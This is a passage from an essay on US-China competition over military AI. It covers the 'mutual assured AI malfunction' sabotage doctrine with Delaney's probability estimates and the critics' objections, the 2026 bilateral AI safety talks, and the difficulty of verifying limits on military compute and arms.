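AI is harder to build in a clearly defensive form than mines are. A country can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems or to break into another country's, and a rival cannot tell from outside which it will do. An American build-up of military AI would therefore probably alarm China more than a build-up of mines, even if both were meant for defence.

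### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Some writers expect the two countries to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a great power would hack a rival's data centres, or even strike them with missiles, to stop it from developing superintelligence alone.

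Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, assuming that the United States leads. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would be willing to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent. He gives the same chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to his guesses, since it would be about 51 per cent if each premise were 80 per cent likely and 13 per cent if each were 50 per cent likely.

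Critics dispute each premise. Nuclear weapons might protect China even from a country with superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up, or fear that an attack on American soil would start a war. There is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes too dangerous to tolerate, so the leading country could keep expanding its project in small steps. It could also move its work into underground or widely separated data centres. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without an exact limit, and that China could begin with small acts of sabotage to show that it was serious.

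MAIM would do little about the imbalance that Amodei describes. It aims to stop one country from getting far ahead in AI, so at best it would preserve parity. China could still use AI as good as America's to build more drones and missiles. With neither country far ahead, the first premise would give no one a reason to attack data centres. The United States could threaten China's data centres anyway if China's military AI worried it, but it would then be threatening war over an ordinary build-up.

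A policy based on sabotage would also conflict with protecting American models. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want remote data centres with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch projects and disrupt them without killing many people. The weaker security would also let China copy the models. A government that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to hide its most advanced work, which would make its rival more suspicious.

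### Verified limits and guarantees

The United States and China have begun to talk about restraint. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After another meeting in November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reported. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

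The November agreement would barely limit either country's military use of AI. One officer could approve a list of 1,000 targets that software had chosen, and that would count as human involvement. The agreement, as Bessent described it, also doesn't address how many drones each side builds or how much compute it gives its armed forces.

Qi suggests that during a crisis, the two armed forces could use a direct channel to ask each other whether a strange event involving AI was real, local, faked or spreading. They would exchange a few facts, such as when it happened, what it affected and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later. This could prevent an accidental war, but it would not change the balance of strength.

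Limits on AI itself would require verification, and the military share of compute, which matters most to Amodei's argument, is the hardest thing to verify. Two countries could plausibly verify a limit on total compute, because large data centres need so much power and cooling that inspectors or satellites could find most of them. To verify the military share, inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating, which neither armed force would want to reveal.

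A government could also break such a limit quickly. If a treaty allowed each country to put 5 per cent of its compute to military use, either could raise its share to 50 per cent as soon as the data and software were ready. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of such a breakout makes arms control for superintelligence extremely unstable, because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Delaney is more hopeful that good verification could keep both sides in an agreement, since neither would then break it first out of fear. ChinAI adds that chips might one day help verify an agreement, but that tighter export controls make Chinese cooperation on this less likely.

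Limits on large weapons would be easier to verify and would address the imbalance more directly. Inspectors can count warships and missile launchers whether or not AI designed them, as American and Soviet inspectors did with missiles in the late 1980s. Small drones would escape such a treaty, because a factory that makes camera drones can also make armed ones. China would also have to agree, but it has so far refused limits on its nuclear forces and has little reason to accept limits while its forces are growing.

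Governments could also promise not to use an advantage in AI to overthrow each other. Delaney considers a version in which the United States writes rules for its models that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the US armed forces were using those models. Such a promise would be easier to believe under AI parity, because a country that broke it would face a rival with equally good AI.
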